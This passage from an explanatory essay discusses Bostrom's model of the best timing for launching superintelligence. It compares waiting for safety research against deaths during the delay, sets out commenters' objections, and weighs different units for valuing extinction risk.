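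|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

In reality, developers can also wait while research makes AI safer. Let A be the chance that a person is still alive when the launch happens, and P the risk of extinction at that time. Their expected remaining life is then:

40 × (1 − A) + A × (1 − P) × 1,400

The part before the plus sign is the time people alive now can expect to live before the launch. Waiting lowers P but also lowers A, since about 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose P starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. A year's delay lowers the risk by two percentage points, to 18%. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of a very long life, so their deaths lower the average chance of a very long life by about two points, which roughly cancels the gain. Under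 these assumptions, the best delay is only eight months.

| Yearly cut in remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
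| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.4, as a reader who reran the model pointed out.)

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger, and if there is no progress, waiting achieves nothing.

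Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the real system. In one scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. If developers could skip the first five years, it would be even better to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Attitudes to risk and how heavily people discount later years can greatly change these delays and Jones's thresholds.

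Bostrom doesn't think the model is enough to settle any policy question. A badly designed pause could shift development to less careful developers or become permanent. Old, sick and very poor people gain most from an early launch, while young people who are already comfortable have more reason to wait.

### Objections to the timing model

Most of the published objections are comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and many are about what the paper leaves out. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves out both. Another commenter thought it sociopathic to be indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive dies happy. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might form part of a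 more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He also thought governments come closer to serving living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That may be true, but a government can put living citizens first and still care a lot about extinction.

The reader who reran the model tested the effect of a little concern for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, a selfish person would wait eight months and could expect about 1,120 years of life. Someone willing to give up a tenth of those years would wait 11 years and could still expect about 1,008. The longer delay lowers the risk of extinction from about 19% to 6%. In the running example, where F is 10%, that gain of about 12 percentage points in survival would be worth more than 120 basis points of future value. But about a quarter of the people alive today would die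 during the wait. Bostrom's short delays therefore depend on giving future generations almost no weight, at least at this level of risk.

The same reader also compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97% of people. On average, both lose the same number of life-years, but in the second case the survivors can rebuild. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery produces very unequal outcomes and may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology is not. Both points are reasonable, but neither accounts for the value of the survivors' future. Jones acknowledges the same limitation in his growth model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population. He thinks people who see a difference might accept less risk.

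Other commenters questioned the benefits. Suppose only a tenth of people got the 100-year lives in the first example, and everyone else still had 40. The average would be 46 years, and S would have to exceed 87% to make AI worthwhile. AI might also make some people's lives worse than death, for example if whoever controlled it kept others in permanent servitude. If this happened in a tenth of surviving futures, and each year of such a life was as bad as a good year is good, the average would fall from 100 years to 80 and the break-even value of S would rise from 40% to 50%.

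Another complaint was that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. This matters because the case for hurrying depends on people dying while they wait. In one of his scenarios, AGI already exists and carries an 80% risk. The best pause is 6.3 years at today's death rate but 18 years if the death rate first falls to the level superintelligence would achieve. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would be a good reason to wait longer.

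If the model gives a best delay of three years today, rerunning it after a year of steady research progress gives two years, because the research has lowered the starting risk. The launch date stays the same. This answers a commenter's worry that each yearly rerun would give another three years, so the launch would never come.

### What these units gain and lose

Money is useful here because we can observe how people trade it against risk, for instance in the extra pay they demand for dangerous work. We have no comparable evidence for F, because nobody trades money for basis points of future value. Estimates in dollars or life-years also make sense to people who reject longtermism, and they don't require guessing how good the best feasible future would be.

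However, the evidence on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death comes mostly from very small risks. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 20% risk of death would be worth $2 million to each person, which is more than most people could ever pay. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so a sum in dollars gives more weight to the lives of the rich. Counting life-years avoids this bias because each year counts the same regardless of income.

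Neither unit counts future generations unless someone adds them. In one case, Jones includes a single future generation as large as the present population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average person today. This triples the value at stake and raises the best budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. But even the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios contains about 12,500 times as many future people as are alive now. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that, because of this difference, people who mainly value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity as a whole. Binder worried that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, since it could make a selfish developer more willing to launch.

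The units also change what counts as a catastrophe. Measured in life-years for people alive now, an AI takeover that killed everyone but led to a flourishing civilisation of digital minds would be a total loss, whereas in S × F it might count as survival. A permanent, worthless dictatorship that began after everyone now alive had died would be no loss in life-years.

Someone who cares about both present people and the long-term future may want to add the two sums. Forethought's S × F covers only value after 2100, so the years people live before then are a separate benefit. But if a successful AI gave people 1,400-year lives, about 95% of those years would come after 2100, and S × F already includes them.
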